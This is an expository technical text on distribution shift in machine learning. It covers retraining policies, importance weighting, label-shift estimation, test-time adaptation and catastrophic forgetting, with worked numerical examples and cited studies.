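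A model's weights can't contain an event that happened after training, so the probe can only pick up signs that a fact was likely to change, such as a coach who had already been in the job for a long time. The answers to some questions also change more often in general. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) trains a classifier to separate questions whose answers almost never change from those whose answers usually change within several years. The classifier can do this without information about whether a particular answer has changed.

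The probe could also have relied on the year in the question, since facts that had changed were concentrated in questions about recent years. Elbadry and colleagues therefore used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the AUC by an average of 7 points. They also gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs, choosing facts that had changed between the two dates. The probe score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff in at least 97.5% of cases. They argue that this rules out every explanation based on the question itself. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, so the two probes could have learned to respond differently to the same year or type of question.

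The models seem to make little use of this information. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction associated with outdated answers from the embeddings, none of Llama-2's 300 test answers changed, and fewer than 10% changed in two other models. Adding a large amount of the same direction did make outdated answers less likely, so the later layers can respond to it. Removing a single direction also doesn't rule out that the models use related information elsewhere in the embedding.

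## Adapting after a shift, with and without labels

After a shift, engineers can retrain a model on recent labelled examples, but they have to decide how many to use and when to retrain. Without labels for the new data, they can still correct the model if they know something about what has stayed the same.

### How far back to look

Old data reduce noise but describe a world that has gone. Suppose a mean rises by v at every step, and we estimate it by averaging the last n observations, each with noise of standard deviation s. The noise in the average has variance s²/n. The observations are about n/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true mean by about vn/2. The expected squared error is therefore

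error ≈ v²n²/4 + s²/n

The error is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means v²n/2 = s²/n². Solving for n gives

n = (2s²/v²)^(1/3)

For s = 1 and v = 0.01, the best window is about 27 observations, with an error of 0.055. A window of 200 has an error of about 1.0, nearly all from lag, and a window of 5 has an error of 0.20, nearly all from noise. If the mean moves eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the smallest possible error is four times as large.

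The best choice is different after a single jump of size J. An average of k new observations has an error of s²/k, while an average of very many old ones has an error of about J². The new average is therefore better only once k exceeds s²/J². This threshold is 4 observations if the jump is half a standard deviation, and 100 if it is a tenth. Below the threshold, the old average is more accurate, even for someone who knows that the jump has happened.

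### Choosing the window without knowing the speed

Classifiers face the same trade. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarise the standard result for independent examples, one per step. Let Δ be a limit on how far the distribution moves in one step. Let ν be the *VC dimension* of a family of classifiers, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way (3 for straight lines in a plane). Training on the last r examples gives an excess error, compared with the best classifier in the family, of order

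√(ν/r) + rΔ

With the best r, the error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method can improve on that in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Halving the error therefore requires the distribution to change one eighth as fast.

The calculation requires Δ, which engineers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal's method doesn't need it. The method compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. If the difference is small enough to be noise, it doubles r and compares again. Otherwise it stops and uses the latest r examples.

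In the moving-mean example, suppose the program stops when the two averages differ by more than three standard errors. At r = 32, the expected difference is 0.16 and the limit is 0.375, so it usually continues. At r = 64, the expected difference is 0.32 and the limit is 0.265, so it usually stops. The error with 64 observations is about 0.12, roughly twice the minimum, but the program doesn't require v as an input.

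For classifiers, the program finds the one whose error rate differs most between the two windows. It can do this by flipping the labels in the newer half of the data and training on both halves together. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available for any window. The constants are large, and the proof multiplies the noise term by 21. The theorem is therefore more informative about how the error scales than about its size.

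The method can also do much better than the standard result when the distribution keeps changing but stays close to where it started. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the labels of two small groups of inputs alternate. The distribution moves by Δ at every step, yet no past distribution is more than Δ from the current one. Their method can use the whole history, with an error of order Δ once the history is long enough, whereas a window chosen from Δ alone guarantees only an error of order Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.001, these errors are 0.001 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

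For many families of classifiers, finding the largest difference exactly takes too much computation. An approximation still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) also replaced the worst-case estimate of the noise with one computed from the data, though only for estimating the frequencies of discrete outcomes.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

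Retraining on a schedule is wasteful when nothing has changed, while retraining in response to an alarm can fail because the alarm goes off late, too often or not at all. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) compares the two approaches on forecasts of the load on Alibaba's servers. An LSTM used 12 minutes of data on processor, memory, disk and network use to predict the next 4 minutes. The alarm went off when the average of the last 20 errors exceeded the average error on validation data held out before deployment. Each alarm triggered one gradient step, which takes much less computation than full retraining.

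In most of the tests, Miao and colleagues injected a shift by rescaling the data by up to 50%, either abruptly, gradually, in cycles, or with abrupt and gradual changes combined. They also tested the unaltered data. The table gives the mean absolute error, which for the tests with an injected shift is averaged over the four kinds.

| Data | No updates | Update at every step | Update every 8 steps | Update on alarm |
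|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, injected shift | 0.1736 | 0.1641 | 0.1678 | 0.1682 |
| Containers, injected shift | 0.0884 | 0.0153 | 0.0283 | 0.0177 |
| Machines, natural shift | 0.1652 | 0.1588 | not tested | 0.1629 |
| Containers, natural shift | 0.0312 | 0.0139 | not tested | 0.0312 |

With injected shifts, Miao and colleagues report that the alarm captured 54% of the benefit of constant updating on the machine data and 96% on the container data, using 20% of the resources. But the 20% is a program setting, not a measurement. It is nominally the share of machines that each update covers, yet every update used all of them. Raising the setting from 10% to 100% raised the reported resource use tenfold and changed almost nothing else. In a timed run with an abrupt shift, where the alarm captured about 70% of the benefit, it cut the number of updates from 300 to 37. The time spent on updates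 fell by only 45%, because each one took over four times as long. The alarm therefore saved time, but much less than the reported 80% saving in resources implies.

The alarm beat a schedule more clearly on the container data than on the machine data. On the machine data, updating every 8 steps took about as many updates as the alarm and did slightly better on three of the four kinds of shift. In another table in the same paper, a similar schedule did slightly worse on all four, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. On the container data, the alarm did better on all four, often by a wide margin. On the cyclical shift, though, the alarm led to about 60 updates, and a schedule with 60 did nearly as well.

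On the unaltered machine data, the alarm captured 36% of the benefit with updates at 11.6% of steps. On the unaltered container data it never went off, although constant updating cut the error by more than half. Miao and colleagues take the lack of alarms as evidence that the data were stable and the alarm was suitably cautious. But the gain from constant updating means that either the data had shifted without raising the error above its validation level or the original training had left room for improvement, and an alarm based on a rise in error can miss both.

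The result for the gradual injected shift depended heavily on the threshold. The shift raised the fixed model's error only from 0.0312 to 0.0329, but this still set off about 42 alarms, and adaptation captured 93% of the available benefit.

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) gave every policy the same budget of 5, 10 or 20 full retrainings. The model was a linear classifier, and in the main artificial test the labelling rule began to change halfway through 10,000 examples. The table gives percentage accuracy after that point.

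| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Alarm when the error rate exceeds a limit | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The schedule did clearly better than the alarms under abrupt and gradual shift, while the alarms' lead under recurring shift was not statistically significant. The error limit caused false alarms that used up 66–77% of the retrainings before the rule had changed, and ADWIN often failed to react to the gradual change. The error limit worked much better when retraining was slow. Its accuracy under abrupt shift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the program couldn't start a new retraining while another was running, which left some retrainings for after the change. A minimum gap between retrainings might therefore fix much of the problem.

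Dasari also found that the choice of policy hardly mattered if the model made a small update after every labelled example. Accuracy was then about 77% with or without full retraining. However, Dasari tested a linear model that received labels immediately. Constant updating can make a neural network lose old abilities.

Alarms look better when compared with a schedule that retrains often. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, report that retraining only after alarms gave accuracy comparable to retraining on every new batch of malware, with far fewer retrainings. Unlike Dasari, they did not test a schedule with equally few retrainings. They also tuned the classifiers on the test data, which makes all the accuracies too high, though they did so for every policy.

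How sensitive an alarm should be depends on costs. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule, which is to retrain when

P(shift) > (cost of retraining) / (cost of keeping an outdated model)

If retraining costs $1,000 and an outdated model would lose $20,000, retraining is worthwhile when the probability that the model is outdated is above 5%. If retraining costs $15,000, the threshold is 75%. A detector with a fixed significance level doesn't account for these costs. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) found that such detectors retrain far too often when retraining is expensive. The paper's alternative forecasts the future error of both the current model and a retrained one, and accounts for the uncertainty in those forecasts. It had lower total costs than existing methods on seven datasets.

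### Reweighting examples under covariate shift

All of these methods need recent labels. Without them, engineers can still correct for covariate shift, because the old labels remain valid. If p(x) is the old frequency of an input and q(x) the new one, each old example gets the weight q(x)/p(x), called the *density ratio*. When we average over the old data, p(x) cancels:

Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · loss(x) = Σ q(x) · loss(x)

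The weighted loss on old data therefore equals, on average, the loss on new data.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has 900 photographs and 100 cartoons to train on, but half of the new images are cartoons. Each photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each cartoon a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The loss now reflects the new mixture, but it depends heavily on only 100 cartoons. The 1,000 weighted images carry as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, according to the standard formula (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights).

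The loss of information can be much worse. If the inputs move from N(0, 1) to N(2, 1), the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which has no upper limit, and 1,000 old examples carry only about as much information as 18 from the new distribution. If the old data contain no cartoons, reweighting them cannot help. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes a ratio that is either bounded or known exactly.

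In practice, engineers have to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in shift detection. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue that this works badly on complex data such as images, because good weights require good features and learning good features for the new data requires the weights. Their method alternates between estimating the weights and learning the features.

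Even correct weights may have little effect on a deep network. Weights make some training errors count more than others, but a network that can fit every training example doesn't have to trade one error for another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect on how many test images the network classified as dogs.

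Early stopping and a penalty on large network weights each preserved some of the effect of importance weighting. But the strength of the correction then depends on the density ratio and also on the stopping time or penalty, which Byrd and Lipton see no principled way to set. A smaller study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect fades.

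Reweighting also fails if P(y|x) has changed. In the flip example the inputs don't shift, so every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect. If both the inputs and P(y|x) change, the weights concentrate training on the most relevant inputs, but the labels are outdated.

### Recovering the new label frequencies

The method of Lipton and colleagues uses the classifier's mistakes to correct for label shift. It starts from the *confusion matrix*, which records how often the classifier predicts each label for each true label. Under label shift, only the mix of classes changes. Each class looks the same as before, so the classifier makes the same mistakes on it at the same rates.

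Suppose that on held-out data, 4% of patients have pneumonia, and a classifier flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 0.8 · 4% + 0.05 · 96% = 8% of all patients. Later it flags 17%. If q is the new share of patients with pneumonia, then

0.8q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.17

which gives q = 0.12/0.75 = 16%. The share of flagged patients has roughly doubled, but the disease is four times as common. With more classes, the program solves one such equation for each possible answer.

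The estimate can also be used to correct individual predictions. Pneumonia is now 4 times as frequent, and its absence is 84/96 = 0.875 times as frequent, so the odds of pneumonia for any X-ray are 4/0.875 = 4.6 times as high. A patient whose probability of pneumonia was 30% under the old frequencies now has a probability of 66%. This correction is applied to the network's output, so it avoids the problem that weights lose their effect during training, but it requires the original probabilities to be accurate.

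The classifier can be poor as long as it responds differently to different classes, but a poor classifier magnifies noise. In the example, we divide by 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so an error of 1 point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.3 points in q. If the classifier flagged 30% of pneumonia patients and 20% of others, the same error would become 10 points. Every class must also appear in the training data, so the method can't estimate the frequency of a new disease. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes variants that use the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers.

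The method gives wrong answers if the classes no longer look the same. Suppose the disease is still at 4%, but a new X-ray machine makes the classifier flag 10% of healthy patients instead of 5%. It now flags 12.8% of all patients, and the equation gives a pneumonia rate of 10.4%, more than twice the true one. This error can't be detected from the flagged share, though some violations can. If the classifier flagged only 3% of patients, the estimate would be −2.7%, which a large sample couldn't produce under pure label shift.

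Unlabelled data often can't show which correction to use. In the earlier cough example, the epidemic raises the share of patients who cough from 10% to 14%, and a coughing patient's chance of pneumonia from 0.9% to 32%. If dusty air had caused the extra coughing instead (covariate shift), that chance would still be 0.9%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so a doctor needs outside knowledge or a few confirmed diagnoses to choose between them.

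### Updating a network on its own predictions

*Test-time adaptation* updates a deployed network on the unlabelled inputs it receives. An influential method is Tent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal features. Such a layer subtracts a feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Tent does two things with each batch of new inputs:

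1. It computes the means and standard deviations from the new batch instead of using those from training.
2. It adjusts the scales and offsets by gradient descent to make the predictions more confident.

*Entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p summed over the predicted class probabilities, measures how confident a prediction is. It is 0.97 bits for probabilities of 60% and 40%, 0.47 bits for 90% and 10%, and zero for complete certainty. Correct predictions are usually more confident, so if blur has made a network less confident, reducing the entropy of its predictions often makes them more accurate too.

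Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested Tent on three standard image sets, damaged in 15 ways, such as with noise or blur. Accuracy rose for every kind of damage, by an average of 23 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 15 on ImageNet.

But low entropy doesn't require correct predictions. A network that classifies every image as a cat with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, so without labels it gets the same loss as a network that is certain and always correct. A small bias towards one class can therefore grow, because each update starts from the network the last one produced. Researchers call the result *collapse*.

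Correlated inputs make collapse more likely. If a camera sends a batch of only cat images, subtracting the batch mean removes much of what the images have in common. The network may then spread them over several classes, and the entropy update makes it more confident in those answers. In the ImageNet test, Zhou and colleagues varied how strongly images of the same class arrived together. Tent still raised accuracy by 14 points with moderate correlation and by 4 points with stronger correlation. With the strongest correlation, accuracy fell by 13 points and did not improve for any kind of image damage.

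Long streams are also risky because small errors have more time to build up. In 2023, the study that introduced RDumb tested adaptation methods on long streams of images whose damage kept changing. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. RDumb, which simply resets the network to its original weights at regular intervals, matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

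Resets limit how far errors can accumulate, but they also discard useful adaptation, so choosing the interval between them is a trade-off, like choosing the length of a data window. A gentler option is to keep a second copy of the network, the *teacher*, whose weights are a running average of the adapting network's weights. The adapting network then trains on the teacher's predictions. If each step moves the teacher 0.1% of the way towards the current weights, 100 bad steps move it less than 10% of the way. CoTTA, a method from 2022, combines an averaged teacher with small random resets, which return a few weights to their original values at each step. Averaging protects against brief disturbances, but if the updates keep pointing in the wrong direction, the teacher's weights will eventually drift that way too.

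None of these safeguards helps with a pure concept shift, because Tent's updates depend only on the inputs.

### How long recovery takes

Zhou and colleagues also developed a theory of how quickly test-time adaptation can work. They define *recovery complexity* as the number of steps after a shift until the probability of an excess error above ε falls to at most δ and stays there. The definition assumes that the distribution doesn't change again. The excess is measured relative to the network that minimises the substitute loss, such as entropy, among those with weights close to the original ones. That network may be much less accurate than one trained with labels, so recovery in this sense may not restore the old accuracy.

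Their main result is that, when the substitute loss is a good guide to the true one, the recovery time is of order

C / (B · α² · ε)

apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the size of the shift. B is the number of inputs in a batch, and C is 1 for independent inputs and larger for correlated ones. The *alignment* α measures how strongly the direction that reduces the substitute loss also reduces the true loss. They prove both that no method of this kind can be faster and that plain gradient descent is about this fast.

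Halving α therefore quadruples the recovery time. In a simulation with batches of 16, recovery took 19 steps at α = 0.2, 77 at α = 0.1 and 322 at α = 0.05. Larger batches help in proportion to their size, but correlation between inputs cancels some of that gain. If C is 5, a batch of 64 is equivalent to about 13 independent inputs.

If the substitute loss is biased, the error bound for gradient descent includes a term that more time doesn't remove. Zhou and colleagues also write that no algorithm can guarantee recovery if the bias is too large. Their lower bound doesn't establish this, because the minimum time it gives gets shorter as the bias grows.

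The experiments support the importance of alignment. On the ImageNet streams, alignment fell as correlation rose, and it was negative in the one case where Tent did harm. Alignment is less useful for comparing datasets, since CIFAR-10 had the weakest alignment of the three datasets but the largest gain in accuracy. Measuring α also requires labels, so an engineer can't use it to monitor a system that has none.

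The theory also limits how often a network can cope with new shifts. On average over a stream, the probability of an excess error above the target is at most

δ + (number of shifts + 1) · (recovery time) / (length of the stream)

For example, with 19 abrupt shifts in 10,000 steps, a recovery time of 77 steps and δ = 5%, the limit is 5% + 20 · 77/10,000, or about 20%. If a shift occurs every 77 steps, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

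## Why training on new data erases old abilities

Training a network on recent data can make it worse at things it could do before, even when the old answers are still correct. A sharp loss of this kind is called *catastrophic forgetting*. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching addition to a small network. According to AI Engineer's online guide *Continual Learning*, the network first learned sums involving one and then sums involving two, and the second round of training badly disrupted its answers to the first set.

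Forgetting is the main obstacle to *continual learning*, which means training one network on a sequence of data or tasks so that it gains new abilities and keeps old ones.

### Two tasks and two weights

A model with only two weights can already forget. Suppose its prediction is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A has a single example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. The prediction for this input is w₁, so training from (0, 0) ends at w = (1, 0). Task B also has a single example, the input (1, 1) with target 0. With the weights from task A, the prediction for this input is w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the squared error is 1. The error depends equally on both weights, so gradient descent lowers them by equal amounts. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.8, −0.2). Training ends at (0.5, −0.5), where the prediction for task B is 0 but the prediction for task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

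Training on B caused *interference* by changing w₁, which both tasks depend on. Task B's loss, (w₁ + w₂)², has no term for A, so the damage to A didn't affect the gradient. Changing only w₂ could have solved B without affecting A, because A's input multiplies w₂ by zero. The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the forgetting. Any weights that add up to zero solve B, and gradient descent went to the nearest ones.

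Large networks usually have even more weight settings that work for both tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that when a network has many more weights than it needs, there is probably a solution to the new task close to the solution to the old one. Training on shuffled data from both tasks would normally find weights that work for both, so the difficulty comes from training on one task after the other.

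### When forgetting is useful

In the flip example, training in date order makes a model forget the slope of 1, as the new regime requires. Forgetting is harmful only if the old answers are still correct and the old inputs may return. It can therefore help under concept shift, but not under covariate shift alone. AI Engineer gives the example of a policy change, after which the ability to give the old answer is no longer useful.

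Testing a model only on its new task won't reveal harmful forgetting. AI Engineer cites a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on harmless data made GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama 2 respond worse to harmful requests. Average scores can also hide losses. In an invented example from the same guide, average accuracy on three skills rises from 65% to 76% while accuracy on one of them falls from 85% to 70%.

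### Replay

*Replay* mixes stored or generated old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, adding task A's example makes the loss

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂)²

which is zero only at (1, −1). Even a small share of old data leads to the same solution. If A's term counts a tenth as much, the minimum stays where it was, but gradient descent approaches it about eight times more slowly. The share matters more when the tasks conflict, because it then determines the compromise between them.

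A small share of old data can also reduce forgetting in large networks. *Frozen in Time* (2026) took a model pretrained on many kinds of physics simulation and fine-tuned it on simulated flow around a cylinder. Within five passes through the data, its errors on simulations of scattered sound were 4.6 to 14.6 times as large as before. The study then trained the model on real measurements, and mixing in a small share of the cylinder simulations largely restored its accuracy on those simulations.

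*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a small language model in stages to translate requests into settings for computing systems. Without replay, the model began to omit standard clauses and produce nonexistent settings. On one of two task sequences, it did no better than a program that copies the answer to the most similar training example. Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting and brought the results close to those of training on all the tasks together.

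Replay requires storing old examples, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store grows with each one. Engineers can limit its size, but it may then lose rare cases. If the store holds a random 1,000 of the 100,000 examples seen so far, each example has a 1% chance of being in it. There is then a 60% chance that it contains no examples of a disease with 50 cases.

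*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks, for 500,000 steps each. One algorithm, SAC, kept its earlier skills as long as enough examples of them remained in its store of a million steps. Two other algorithms showed forgetting after the tasks changed.

Some organisations aren't allowed to keep old data. One alternative is to use the trained network itself as the memory. MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, describes one such method, ReCL. Its developers report large gains on standard image sets and on data from a precision-machining process at Bosch.

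### A penalty on changing important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old examples during later training. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which, near a minimum, measures how sharply the old loss curves as weight i changes.

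After task A, w* is (1, 0). Task A's loss is (w₁ − 1)², whose second derivative is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. With λ = 1, the penalty is therefore (w₁ − 1)², the same term that replay added. Training again ends at (1, −1).

An equal penalty on both weights doesn't work as well. Minimising (w₁ + w₂)² + (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² gives (2/3, −1/3), so the model predicts 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and both are wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem on handwritten digits, where each new task scrambled the pixels differently. An equal penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence and its error rate grew only modestly. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, which shares the original's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting,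 though it slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring it from 0 for random play to 10 for at least human-level play on every game. With ordinary training the agent never scored above 1, but with EWC it learned several games. The EWC agent also had a separate short-term store for each game, a way to recognise which game it was playing, and a few weights reserved for each game, so EWC wasn't its only protection against forgetting.

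EWC matches replay in the two-weight example partly because of the order of the tasks. Suppose the model starts at (0, 0) and learns B first. It already predicts 0, so the weights don't change. Both weights get an importance of 2, because changing either one alone would spoil the prediction. Training on A then minimises

(w₁ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂²

and ends at (0.5, 0), where the model predicts 0.5 for both tasks. The solution (1, −1) is still available, and moving the weights there in opposite directions would do no harm to B. But the penalty treats each weight separately, so it counts this as two harmful changes. Keeping track of every pair of weights would fix the problem here, but a network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

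Even the simple version stores each weight's old value and importance, which adds 16 billion numbers for a model with 8 billion weights.

### Separate weights for new data

Engineers can also freeze a model's old weights and train a small set of new ones, as in *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares this to adding a sticky note to a cookbook. It reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way, but that the method can't handle large changes in skill.

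In the two-weight model, we could freeze (1, 0) and train a correction of (−0.5, −0.5) for task B. With the correction switched off, the prediction for A is still 1. But if the correction is always on, the combined weights are (0.5, −0.5) and the model forgets A as much as before. Separate weights therefore help only if the system can identify which ones to use for each input. Reusing the same added weights for each new task also brings back interference. The small language model that invented settings was trained this way, with one adapter updated in successive stages.

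Knowing the task may not be enough if the network has to combine tasks. As AI Engineer points out, a network that learns to tell cats from dogs and then cows from horses hasn't necessarily learned to tell cats from cows.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that all these remedies are harder to apply to language models. The original training data may be unavailable, penalties take extra storage and computation, and separate weights often have to be designed for each task. Newer methods are designed to avoid these problems. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) trained all 8 billion weights of a Llama model on a series of text-classification tasks. In one run, final average accuracy was 41.3% with ordinary training and 76.8% with the paper's method, which stores no old examples.

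### Updating language models with new web text

Developers can avoid forgetting by retraining a language model from scratch on old and new text together, but this is expensive. In the seminar report *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues call repeated retraining unsustainable.

*TiC-LM* tested whether continued training could replace retraining from scratch. It trained models with 3 billion weights on web text from May 2013, then updated them on each of the next 113 monthly collections, up to July 2024. For comparison, it trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of data.

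The table shows each method's loss minus that of a model trained on text from the whole period, so lower is better. A difference of 0.08 means the method gives the correct next token about 8% less probability on average.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
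| Half replay, with shrinking training steps | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Replay removed over 90% of the excess loss on earlier text, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) removed about a third. Continued training with replay and training steps that shrank over the years used 2.6 times less computation than periodic retraining. It performed equally well on earlier text and better on newer text.

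The continually trained model does better on newer text partly because a model retrained every two years is often out of date. It also processed 440 billion tokens, twice as many as the last retrained model. When it was trained on 220 billion tokens, its excess loss was 0.025 on earlier text and 0.055 on the current month, worse than retraining on both. Continued training therefore saves computation mainly by not starting again, and that computation can be used to train each version more.

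The best amount of replay depended on the subject. This table shows the excess loss on current material in four subjects. "Equal replay" means that each month so far supplies an equal share of the training text, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the text is new.

| Material | New text only | Half replay | Equal replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
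| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Mathematics changes slowly, and NumPy, a software library from 1995, appears most often in the older web collections. PyTorch came out in 2016, so text from 2013 to 2015 doesn't mention it. Replay also made predictions worse for older versions of PyTorch's documentation, which suggests that the main problem was training time spent on irrelevant text, not confusion between old and new facts.

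Scores on general tests of knowledge and language hardly changed. The final model scored 49.6% without replay and 50.1% with half replay, compared with 50.6% for retraining. A model can therefore get noticeably worse at predicting old web pages without losing much general ability. But no method of continued training beat retraining on every test.

The effect of model size is less clear. *TiC-LM* found slightly less forgetting with 3 billion weights than with 1 billion, while Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more.

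### Learning from a model's own answers

Developers usually teach a pretrained model a new skill in one of two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a language model with 3 billion weights, which they trained to do mathematics, answer science questions or use software tools. They tested its older abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. They found a similar difference in a robot-control model.

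Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and the two methods favour different ones. To test this, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 50%, "2" with 10%, and some odd digit with 40%. Supervised training might use "2" as the label for every even digit, which would shift the network away from its usual answer. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "2" equally, so "4" remains the most likely answer because the network already produces it more often.

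The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the probabilities have moved. It is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, averaged over the new network's answers. A new network that always outputs "2" is always correct, and its divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.3. One that outputs "4" and "2" in their old ratio of five to one is also always correct, but its divergence is only ln(1/0.6) = 0.5.

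The divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. These figures use the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the original model's answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal then chose training labels that were always correct and kept the divergence as small as possible. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

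This relationship, called an "empirical forgetting law", can't hold for every model. In the two-weight example, (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) have the same divergence on task B because they give the same prediction there, but their predictions on task A are very different. Learning from the model's own answers wouldn't help in this example either, because task B has only one correct answer.

Reinforcement learning also requires a way to score answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method for when developers have only examples of good answers:

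1. The model receives a question and writes its own answer.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives the same question together with an expert's answer.
3. Training moves the first copy's probability for each word of its answer towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the first copy's, as in some forms of test-time adaptation. On a tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of problems and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher could see a correct answer, which makes its perfect score less impressive, but its reasoning was also valid in the 50 cases that the researchers checked by hand. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

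Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. The model kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with self-distillation, but supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged earlier skills. They also taught the model facts about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. The table gives accuracy in percent.

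| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91 | 100 |

Continued pretraining may have done poorly partly because its dataset was smaller. The articles contained about 200,000 tokens, and the questions and answers contained about five times as many.

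Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from its context. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. Models still forgot some of what they had learned, and it was hard to use the method to teach a model to reason in writing if the model didn't already do so.

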